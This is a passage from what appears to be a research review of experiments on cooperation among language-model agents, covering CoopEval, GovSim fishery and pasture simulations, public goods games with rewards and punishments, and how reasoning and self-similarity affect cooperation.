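*CoopEval* compares reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation. Its populations mix Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The prompts give the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1, and instruct each agent to maximise its own points.

The same players meet every round under repetition, while under reputation partners change every round and each agent sees its new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version of this record also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. Mediation lets agents have a third party choose for them under a published rule, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates. Contracts let them agree on payments that depend on what each player does. The agents propose and vote on the mediators and contracts.

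*Example: in* CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 1. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.*
*If a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, the defector ends with 1 and the partner with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.*

The table combines *CoopEval*'s results for four games on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each gain by undercutting the other's price.

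| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9% | 6% | 3% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 43% | 2% | 10% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's actions only | 41% | 67% | 4% | 17% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 89% | 36% | 33% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 81% | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 78% | 71% | 88% | 80% |

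Reputation did worst of the four mechanisms, even though all four can in theory sustain full cooperation in these games. Under contracts and mediation, an outside party enforces the agreement, so agents do not have to trust one another. Reputation offers no such guarantee. In 58% of decisions under reputation, the agents' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about what others would do. Mixing models probably added to this uncertainty.

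The fuller record contains the information needed to tell whether a refusal was justified, but agents cooperated less when they had it. They seem to have had trouble using it, as Vallinder and Hughes found with earlier models. Agents defected against 80–100% of partners that had defected in the previous round, but they were poor at rewarding good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Timing may explain part of this difference, since only first-round partners have no history and cooperation may have declined later for other reasons.

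*CoopEval* also complicates the claim that capable models follow incentives. When agents saw only their partner's actions in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative payoffs fell from 54% to 41% to 32% of the maximum as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. A selfish planner should cooperate more as that chance rises, because a good reputation is worth more in a longer game.

Several differences could explain why reputation worked so much better in ALIGN than in *CoopEval*. In ALIGN, each agent played only copies of itself, a gift was worth five times its cost instead of twice, and the prompt called the actions "cooperate" and "defect". ALIGN's agents also read plain-language judgments of their partners, whereas *CoopEval*'s agents had to interpret a record of actions. Neither study varied all of these features, but running ALIGN with mixed models and neutral labels would show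 how much its results depend on two of them.

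## Shared-resource simulations: which groups of agents avoid collapse

A group of agents can deplete a shared lake through poor foresight as well as greed, so survival rates in shared-resource experiments are hard to interpret unless researchers can tell the two apart.

### How GovSim works

Piatti and colleagues call their platform GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five agents, all copies of one model, share the fishing lake described earlier for up to twelve months. Each month, every agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program carries out all five choices at once. If the requests add up to more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random, among agents whose requests are not yet filled. A simulated mayor then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. Afterwards, each agent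 writes notes for itself, which the program includes in later prompts.

Two other versions use the same arithmetic with different stories. In the pasture version, shepherds decide how many flocks to graze on 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare. In the pollution version, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a river. The remaining grass or clean water doubles every month, up to 100 hectares or 100% of the river.

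Slight overfishing is enough to ruin the lake, because any shortfall in the stock doubles when the fish reproduce. If the group takes 50 + x tons every month, the stock is 2x tons below 100 after one month, 6x after two and 14x after three.

*Example: if five fishers take 11 tons each instead of the sustainable 10, x is 5 and the stock runs 100, 90, 70, 30. They empty the lake in the fourth month with 39 tons each, instead of the 120 they could have caught in a year.*

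If four fishers take 10 tons, one takes 11 and nobody adjusts, the lake is empty in the sixth month.

A selfish fisher gains by holding back if it expects the lake to last more than six months. Suppose the other four take 10 tons each. A fisher that asks for the whole lake gets the remaining 60 tons and nothing afterwards, while one that holds back earns 10 tons a month. The agents' instructions are to maximise their income "over many months" and give no end date, so they cannot time a final grab. Agents can therefore preserve the lake without caring about one another, as long as they look ahead and expect the others to hold back too.

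### Survival in 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version and counted a run as a survival if the resource lasted all twelve months. Five of the sixteen models, all since superseded, survived at least once. The other eleven usually exhausted the resource in the first month.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
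| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus differ by only one run, so their ranking means little. The differences between versions of the simulation are more informative. GPT-4 Turbo saved the lake in every run but never saved the pasture, although a stable concern for others should not depend on whether the resource is fish or grass. Claude 3 Opus usually saved the pasture but lost the river in the first month of every run. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves one quantity, while the other versions involve two, such as sheep and grass. This explanation fits the GPT models better than it fits Opus.

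A group can also avoid collapse but manage the resource poorly. GPT-4o's fishers preserved the lake in all five runs, but they left a lot of fish that they could safely have taken. They caught an average of 71 tons each, compared with 109 for GPT-4 Turbo's fishers.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishery simulation with eight of the original models, three times each, and every model passed or failed as before. They also tested DeepSeek-V3, which kept the fishery alive in every run and caught nearly the maximum, and GPT-4o mini, whose fishery collapsed in the first month.

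### Poor foresight or greed?

The collapse in the GPT-4o mini runs shows why survival is a poor measure of prosociality. Each agent ended every run with exactly 20 tons, so the agents had evidently divided the whole lake into five equal shares. That division is fair but leaves no fish to breed. Considerate agents that do not plan ahead can therefore destroy a resource that selfish agents with more foresight would preserve.

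Piatti and colleagues tested the models' foresight with four sets of 150 questions. In one set, a model predicted next month's stock, and in another it chose its own catch. In the other two, it calculated the largest catch per fisher that would keep the stock from shrinking, with and without a reminder that everyone catches the same amount. Accuracy accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived, depending on the test. Accuracy in choosing a catch was most strongly related to survival, but that test is nearly the same as the game's first move, so it explains little about why groups survive. The calculation tests are better evidence that foresight matters, although models that calculate well also tend to differ from the others in size and training.

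Being able to calculate the limit was not enough to prevent collapse, however. Llama 3 70B calculated the fishery's limit correctly every time with the reminder and 76% of the time without it. But when asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time, and its groups always emptied the lake in the first month. Either it did not do the calculation, or it did not use the result.

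A further experiment makes the first explanation more likely. It uses universalization, the idea from moral philosophy of judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. In one sentence added to each agent's memory, Piatti and colleagues told the agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount (10 tons for a full lake). Llama 3 70B's groups then survived every run in the fishery and pollution versions, but none in the pasture version. Claude 3 Haiku's survival rate in the fishery rose from 0% to 100%. Across the models, groups lasted four months longer on average. The added sentence did not change the payoffs, so agents that only wanted as much as possible immediately would have had no reason to respond to it.

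But the improvement may have little to do with moral reasoning, because the sentence gives agents the answer to the calculation, and a model could also read it as an instruction to take 10 tons. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, reran the experiment with small open models and concluded that most of the gain came from the explicit number. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, the same sentence took GPT-4o mini from immediate collapse to a perfect score, with every agent catching 10 tons a month.

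Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the game, in which housemates have to remove trash before the house becomes unlivable, and removing it takes each of them time and effort. Eight of eleven models survived every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also note that the agents discussed taking turns, as people do with chores. A simpler explanation is that dividing everything equally, an obvious first answer, clears the house of trash but also empties the lake of fish. Either way, selfish agents would have left the trash for others, so greed is unlikely to explain why so many of these models failed in the fishery.

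Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models with reasoning-oriented training, including DeepSeek R1, outperformed general-purpose models of similar size, as would be expected if foresight is the main obstacle. Older models needed explicit limits in the prompt, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. Silverio and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 could sustain the resource, which contradicts the original conclusion that only the largest models can. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) also attributes most GovSim failures to poor long-term reasoning, and cites work in which agents sustained a shared resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences.

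Tewolde objects that weak reasoning cannot fully explain failures to cooperate, because models with stronger reasoning sometimes cooperate less. Both findings can hold because looking ahead gives even a selfish agent in GovSim a reason to hold back, while in a single-round dilemma it only makes clear that defecting has the higher payoff. Better reasoning can therefore raise survival in the lake scenario without making a model more considerate.

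### What discussion adds

The first catch, like the opening gift in the donor game, comes before any interaction, so a group that empties the lake in the first month has had no chance to develop cooperation. Groups that still have fish after the first month can agree on limits and correct mistakes.

When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four best models, over-use of the resource rose by 22%. The effect on survival was much less clear, because groups lasted only about one month less on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.109). GPT-4o's groups kept the river clean for 9.2 months with discussion and only 2.4 without, but Qwen-110B's groups sustained the lake for longer without discussion. These results therefore don't fully support the claim that communication is critical to cooperation.

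The agents used their discussions mainly to agree on how much to catch. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo classify each message, and it labelled 54% as negotiation, 45% as sharing information or proposing solutions, and only 1% as excuses or punishment. Every catch was public, so each agent had a reputation, but the others seldom used it to reprimand anyone. They also had no way to withhold fish from just one offender. Agents that had overfished usually avoided the subject.

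Piatti and colleagues tested whether an established norm could withstand a selfish outsider by letting four GPT-4o agents run the resource for three months and then adding a newcomer. The newcomer was prompted to want only to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. In one run, it took a large catch in its first month, then reduced it after discussions with the others. Groups with a newcomer survived all five fishery runs but none of the pasture or pollution runs, an overall survival rate of 33.3%. The rate for ordinary groups was 53.3%, but the difference is three runs in fifteen and could easily be chance. The original four agents also differed from those in ordinary groups because they were prompted to care about their village and its people.

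Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups show more clearly what agents can learn from one another. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o mini agent survived every run. In one conversation, after the GPT-4o mini agent had caught 20 tons, a DeepSeek agent suggested a limit of 10 tons, and the GPT-4o mini agent agreed to it if everyone else did the same. Groups with three DeepSeek and two GPT-4o mini agents survived only one run in three. When GPT-4o mini agents were in the majority, the fish were usually gone after the first month, before persuasion could help.

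Following other agents helps only if one of them has identified a sustainable catch limit. If one agent takes 20 tons from a full lake and the other four take 10 each, the stock recovers only to 80 tons. A limit of 10 tons each would then reduce it to 60 tons after one month and 20 after two, so each agent needs to take 8 tons or less. Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger agents cut their catches further when the lake was in danger. Even so, groups of four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average, while groups of only GPT-4 Turbo agents always survived.

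Collapse can also result from mistrust. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without discussion on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and varied only the reasoning steps agents had to follow. Agents that simply chose the most useful action kept the resource going for an average of 26.5% of the twelve rounds. Agents that first predicted what the others would do kept it going for 32.2%. Yuan and colleagues argue that prediction helps so little because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. More elaborate forms of prediction produced results from 16.4% to 46.5%.

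The researchers' own method raised survival to 85.2%. In this method, each agent works out whether anyone already owns part of the resource, and whether the task requires the agents to act together, take turns or divide something up. When the researchers removed the question about ownership, survival fell to 58.1%, because the agents divided up the full stock instead of the sustainable catch, the same mistake GPT-4o mini's agents had made. The method lets agents coordinate without discussion, but it also supplies much of the cooperative solution, because its instructions include splitting a contested resource into shares.

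### Telling agents that they are friends or enemies

Curvo and colleagues translated the fishery simulation into Japanese, expecting that text from a more collectivist culture might encourage cooperation. It made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 still survived, GPT-4o lasted 11 months instead of 12, and GPT-4o mini collapsed in the first month in both languages.

Stating the relationships outright had a much larger effect. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each pair of fishers a score from −1 to 1 for their attitude to each other, their trust in what the other said, or their influence on each other. For attitude, 1 meant kindness and affection, and −1 meant hostility and resentment. The researchers prompted agents to consider these relationships in every decision, then combined survival, over-use, income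 and equality into one score out of 100.

Groups of three with all-positive relationships did clearly better than groups with all-negative ones in ten of twelve comparisons across four models and the three kinds of relationship. For GPT-4.1, the difference was more than 80 points in every comparison. Only the stated relationships differed between the two conditions, so a general lack of foresight is unlikely to explain the difference. Unwillingness to cooperate seems able to cause collapse too, at least when a prompt describes the agents as enemies.

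Comparing all-positive relationships with ordinary prompts, which state no relationships, better shows what agents learned in training. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same under both, so its agents apparently treated one another about as well without the instruction. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes scored higher with positive relationships, by as much as 41 points, while GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B scored higher in some cases and lower in others.

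Describing the agents' relationships as neutral in the prompt lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons in groups of three. If agents started from neutrality by default, this description should have changed nothing. The models may assume some goodwill between fishers unless the prompt rules it out, which would be a form of inherited prosociality. Alternatively, the extra text may have distracted them or suggested that the task was about relationships.

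### Survival rates in 2026

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports the most recent survival rates for a range of models. Rehm's fishery has the same stock and growth as the original, but each agent needs 7 units per round to stay in the game. An agent that catches less has to make up the difference from its savings, and drops out permanently if it cannot. In one condition, the agents could only talk. In another, they could also write rules, such as a cap on catches, as short computer programs and vote on whether to enforce them. Rehm ran each model five times per condition.

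| Model | Lake lasted 12 rounds | Lake lasted and nobody starved | The same, when agents could make rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
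| All models | 72.5% | 52.5% | 75.0% |

The best result is no better than in 2024, when GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo also prevented collapse in every fishery run. Small models have improved much more. In 2024, nearly all of them emptied the lake immediately, while most of the small models here usually avoided collapse. However, Rehm's version may be easier because the prompt includes a safe amount to take. If five agents each take the required 7 units, they use 35 in total, well below the sustainable 50.

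GPT-5.4 Mini seems to have relied on that number. Its total catch matches every agent taking 7 units in every round, and there was no inequality between agents. When Rehm ran a second version in which the lake's capacity gradually shrank from 100 to 65, all five GPT-5.4 Mini groups collapsed in round 8, and their total catch was again about 7 units per agent per round. Agents that looked ahead would have caught more while fish were plentiful and saved the surplus.

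Groups of Mistral Large 3 agents had the opposite problem. They never overfished in the first version, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were left at the end, although the lake could have fed them all. Judged only by whether the resource survived, these groups would be a complete success.

Single agents rarely took more than the whole group could sustainably catch, doing so in at most about 1% of choices. Yet in the ordinary version without rules, the agents' combined catch exceeded that limit in 21% of rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5's groups exceeded it every time and lasted only 2.6 rounds on average, even though they could talk. With enforceable rules, four of its five groups survived with nobody starving. Rules brought an overall improvement from 52.5% to 75.0%, but this is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made.

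Rehm's harshest version of the game separates prosociality from foresight better than the original does. The lake shrinks until it can feed only four agents, so unless the group has saved enough, someone has to leave or starve. Even when agents could make rules, only one group in forty lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving. Agents often proposed removing members, but almost always voted against proposals that named who would leave.

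In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on a fixed rule that would permanently remove them. They accepted 4% of the time when fish were plentiful and 34% when the lake could not feed everyone. The increase suggests some agents took the group's needs into account, since leaving helps the others only when food is short. But adding a sentence about duty to the community raised acceptance under scarcity to 91%, and adding one about self-interest cut it to 2.5%. No agents were removed after these votes, so they may just have been playing the part the sentence suggested.

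## Public goods games with rewards and punishments

In a public goods game, players get new tokens every round, so contributing benefits a selfish player only if it changes how the others act later. Unlike a fishery, the game has no stock that a selfish player might preserve for later use. Players can respond to a free rider by withholding their own contributions, but this hurts the whole group. Experimenters therefore sometimes let players pay to reward or punish one another, although a selfish player would rather leave that expense to others.

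### A group with sanctions and a group without

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose in every round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Participants who at first avoided sanctions increasingly moved to the group that had them, and by the final rounds about 93% had joined it.

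Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted this experiment for language models. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent picks one of the two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pool. The program multiplies each pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among that group's members. Every agent then has another 20 tokens, which it can spend on sanctions if it joined the group that allows them. One token buys either a reward that gives another member 1 token or a punishment that takes 3 away. An agent's payoff for the round is

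(20 − c) + 1.6 × C / n + (20 − s) + r − 3p,

where c is its own contribution, C is the total contributed in its group, n is the number of members, s is what it spends on sanctions, and r and p are the rewards and punishments it receives.

*Example: if all seven agents join one group and contribute everything, the pool grows to 140 × 1.6 = 224. Each gets 32 from it and keeps 20 unspent tokens, for a total of 52. If nobody contributes, each ends with 20 + 20 = 40.*
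*If one agent keeps its tokens while six contribute, the pool pays 192 / 7 = 27.4 to each. The free rider ends with 67.4 and the contributors with 47.4.*

A small amount of punishment can correct this. If each of the six contributors spends one token on punishing the free rider, the free rider loses 18 tokens and ends with 49.4, less than the 52 it would have earned by contributing. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, and they have to be larger. To make contributing worthwhile through rewards alone, each contributor would need about 3 tokens from each of the six others in every round, whereas the threat of punishment requires no spending when everyone contributes.

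Members see what each of the others has just contributed before they assign sanctions. However, the program renumbers the agents every round, so nobody can tell who was a free rider earlier. Agents therefore cannot build personal reputations, and can reward or punish one another only for the current round's contributions.

### Contributions, rewards and punishments

The table shows the results for nine models, all since superseded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free riding. They ran most models five times, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once because of the cost.

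| Players | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (2006) | 18.3 | – | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 46.8 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.88 | 41.4 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.7 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.1 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
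| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 37.0 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 41.5 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 43.7 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.5 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.8 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns of behaviour over the 15 rounds. The four models without built-in reasoning (Llama, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) became more cooperative. The o1-mini agents increasingly defected, until their contributions collapsed. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens, whatever happened. The remaining two models swung between cooperation and defection, but each had only one run, so these swings may not be typical.

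Groups that contributed more did not always earn more. Each token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total wealth, while each punishment destroys 4, one from the punisher and three from the target. The o3-mini agents at high effort contributed 12.57 tokens on average and should have earned 47.5 per round. They earned 37, so each agent must have lost an average of more than 10 tokens per round to punishments. They would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o's agents contributed less than Llama's but earned more, because they almost never punished.

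Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. Claude agents in the donor game were similarly reluctant to punish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether the models understand deterrence at all. But the cooperative groups had no free riders by the researchers' definition, so their members had little to punish. The human players faced free riders, at least in the early rounds.

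It is also unclear whether the sanctions caused the cooperation. The experiment had no condition in which sanctions were unavailable, and Llama's agents nearly always joined the group that had them, so we know little about how they would have behaved without sanctions. In a single run where punishments took away only 1 token instead of 3, Llama still contributed 94% of its tokens. It contributed about as much when the multiplier fell to 1.2 or rose to 2.5. Its cooperation looks more like a habit from training than a response to the threat of punishment.

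Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the agents' stated reasons. The cooperative models mentioned encouraging cooperation in 91.5% of contribution decisions, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. But the cooperative models also mentioned maximising their payoff in 84.5% of these decisions, and moral considerations in only 1%. One Llama agent wrote that a full contribution might influence how others rewarded and punished it.

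### Adding reasoning to a single decision

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning more directly. In its main one-round game, four players each have 100 points and either contribute all of them or keep them, and the pool doubles. When GPT-4o answered immediately, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then used chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out its reasoning before it decides. With five or six reasoning steps, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps the cooperation rate was 33%. In a separate test, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. This reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

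GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself, and the prompt contained no instruction to be selfish. In one trial, the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Li and Shirado compare this with a 2012 experiment in which people who decided faster contributed more, though psychologists still dispute what that experiment shows.

They also compared models with and without built-in reasoning in six games, with 100 trials of each. Three of the games measure cooperation. In the dictator game, a player decides how many of its 100 points to give away. The first figure in each cell of the table is for the model without reasoning, and the second is for its reasoning counterpart.

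| Models | Dictator game, share given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | Public goods game, contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47% / 30% | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek R1 | 49% / 28% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41% / 32% | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied widely by developer. Claude still contributed 93% of the time with extended thinking, while DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without reasoning, except in the dictator game. A further weakness of the Gemini comparison is that Gemini 2.0 Flash may have chosen option A simply because it came first. Option A was always the choice to cooperate or to punish, and the model chose it at least 96% of the time in each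 of the four games with labelled options.

The other three games measure willingness to pay to punish, and their results were less consistent. After someone took points from a third person, GPT-4o paid to punish the offender in 98% of trials and o1 did so in 59%. But DeepSeek R1 paid to punish every time, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.

Finally, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds together in groups of four. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group by free-riding on them, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. GPT-4o agents contributed less over time when they played with o1 agents, and o1 agents contributed more when they played with GPT-4o agents. In groups with two agents of each model, cooperation began at 57.5% and ended below 50%.

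Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These figures match the group's gain over the 4,000 points that four players would have if they kept everything for ten rounds. The gain is at most 4,000. The figures cannot be total earnings, because four players would have 4,000 points even if they contributed nothing. Including those 4,000 points, the GPT-4o groups finished with about 1.7 times as much as the o1 groups, not five times.

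### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning often leads models to strategies that are rational for the individual but bad for the group. *CoopEval*, which Guzman Piedrahita co-wrote a year later, complicates this conclusion. The recent models it tested defected in single-round dilemmas with or without reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash earned about as much with reasoning as without, in single-round games and when the same players met repeatedly. The researchers speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning, including models that answer without reasoning first.

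The defence of reasoning models is that they respond to incentives. If a prompt describes a single round and tells an agent to maximise its own points, free riding is the correct choice. When repetition, contracts or mediators made cooperation profitable, *CoopEval*'s agents cooperated much more, and mostly gave self-interest as their reason. The reasoning version of DeepSeek did the same in the ALIGN experiments, giving when gossip made a good reputation valuable and refusing otherwise.

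GPT-4o's results show how much the instructions matter. It contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's public goods game but only about 20% of the time in *CoopEval*'s. *CoopEval* told its agents to maximise their own points and had GPT-4o reason in writing first, while Li and Shirado's prompt stated no goal. Written reasoning alone lowered GPT-4o's cooperation in Li and Shirado's game to 33%. The payoffs cannot explain the difference between the two studies, since a contributor gets back half of what it puts in under both designs (2 / 4 and 1.5 / 3).

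Yet written reasoning does not always have this effect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked all their agents to reason deeply when choosing a group and to explain every contribution, and GPT-4o never free-rode. Their game lasted many rounds and offered sanctions, so an agent that thought ahead could find selfish reasons to contribute. The o3-mini results also fit poorly with the idea that reasoning makes agents less cooperative, because average contributions rose from 9.28 to 11.07 to 12.57 tokens as reasoning effort increased.

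But incentives cannot explain all the free riding. In the seven-agent game, an agent that free-rides gains 15.4 tokens once, but loses 12 in every later round if cooperation collapses. A selfish agent that expects the others to stop contributing after a defection should therefore contribute if it expects at least two more rounds. The o1-mini agents did not sustain this cooperation and averaged 39.8 tokens per round, less than if they had all done nothing. In *CoopEval*'s repeated public goods game, GPT-5.2 also often free-rode in the first round, although future rounds gave it a reason to contribute.

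Both sets of results fit the narrower claim that reasoning makes a model more likely to act on whatever payoff it calculates, and that it often calculates the payoff from one round when the prompt gives it little reason to look ahead. For example, Jung and colleagues found that reminding a reasoning model about the total score made it more responsive to its opponents. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to switch reasoning on and off in one model while separately varying the stated goal and the number of rounds.

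They would also need to vary the wording. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that moral language in the instructions of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma raised cooperation, even though the payoffs stayed the same. The format of the history shown to agents mattered much less, usually shifting cooperation by less than 10 percentage points.

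### Cooperation that does not adapt

Unlike the models that free-ride too readily, some contribute when it makes no sense. Huynh and colleagues tested this with five commercial models in the catastrophe game described earlier. If the six players meet the group's target in equal shares, each contributes 20 of its 40 units and keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps all 40 units with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of catastrophe. The group should therefore contribute only if p is above one half.

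*Example: at a risk of 10%, contributing nothing is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 units per player, and meeting the target is worth 20.*
*At a risk of 90%, contributing nothing is worth 4 units, and meeting the target is still worth 20.*

Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk. With a prompt stating that only the player's own final payoff mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna switched to contributing little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. The other four did not, so stating a selfish goal is not always enough to make a model follow incentives.

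The models also adapted poorly to their partners. Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five scripted players. If these players never contributed, the group could not reach the target, and if they always contributed the maximum, the group would reach it without the model's help. The best response in both cases was to contribute nothing, but no model did so. Two models kept contributing even after the outcome was certain.

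Groups that mixed two models often missed their target if most agents rigidly contributed exactly their share and one agent stopped contributing in the last round. Groups whose members habitually contributed more than their share could make up the shortfall.

Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from these games to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. Within one group, whoever contributes less earns more, except when catastrophe is certain and leaves everyone with nothing. In a population of six, which forms a single group, imitation therefore favoured the model that contributed least, and groups failed more often. In a population of thirty with randomly formed groups, it favoured the model that contributed exactly its share, at least when the risk was moderate or high. A low contributor still earns more than the others in its own group, but agents now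 also compare its average payoff with those of agents in groups that met their targets.

According to *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human cooperation fell from 56.1% with a fixed partner to 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the open models tested showed no such drop, and several cooperated more than people did. The researchers did not repeat each condition in independent runs, so the figures for individual models are uncertain.

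### Playing against copies of oneself

Most of these populations consist of copies of one model, but the agents usually do not know this. If they did, they might cooperate even without reputation or the threat of punishment. An agent that expects its partner to reason exactly as it does can treat its own choice as evidence of what the partner will choose. It then has a reason to cooperate, because mutual cooperation leaves both better off than mutual defection. Philosophers disagree about whether this argument is sound, because one agent's choice to cooperate does not cause the other to cooperate.

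Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. In fact, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B. The two players each received 10 points per round for 20 rounds, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. When the prompt told both players to maximise their own payoff, all four models contributed more if told they were playing themselves, by 2 to 3.3 points on average. When the prompt told both to put the collective first, the same claim made all four contribute less.

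Much of this effect disappeared when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning. When both players were told to be selfish, the changes now ranged from −0.6 to +0.5 points. The repetition may have made the players suspicious. In one of the original games, Claude wrote that this was the seventh reminder of who it was playing.

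In a third experiment, four real copies of a model played together. Telling the models this changed how much some of them contributed, but not in a consistent direction. Claude instructed to favour the collective contributed up to 2.5 points more per round, and so did Qwen3 instructed to be selfish. Llama 4 instructed to be selfish contributed less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), thirteen models played single-round games after reading that the other players ran on the same model. A score of 0 is the payoff from standard selfish play, and 1 is the best joint outcome. In two-player public goods games, GPT-5.6 Luna scored around 0.5, and the small open models Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9. In public goods games with two teams of two or three agents, the best score was 0.25 with two possible actions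 and 0.04 with three. Only the eleven open models played the team games, so the best commercial models might have done better. In every condition, the models were told that the others were copies, so a model that cooperates with everyone would get the same scores.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, did include such a condition. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, they told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. At 100% similarity, six of the nine always cooperated. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, usually on the grounds that it could not influence the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

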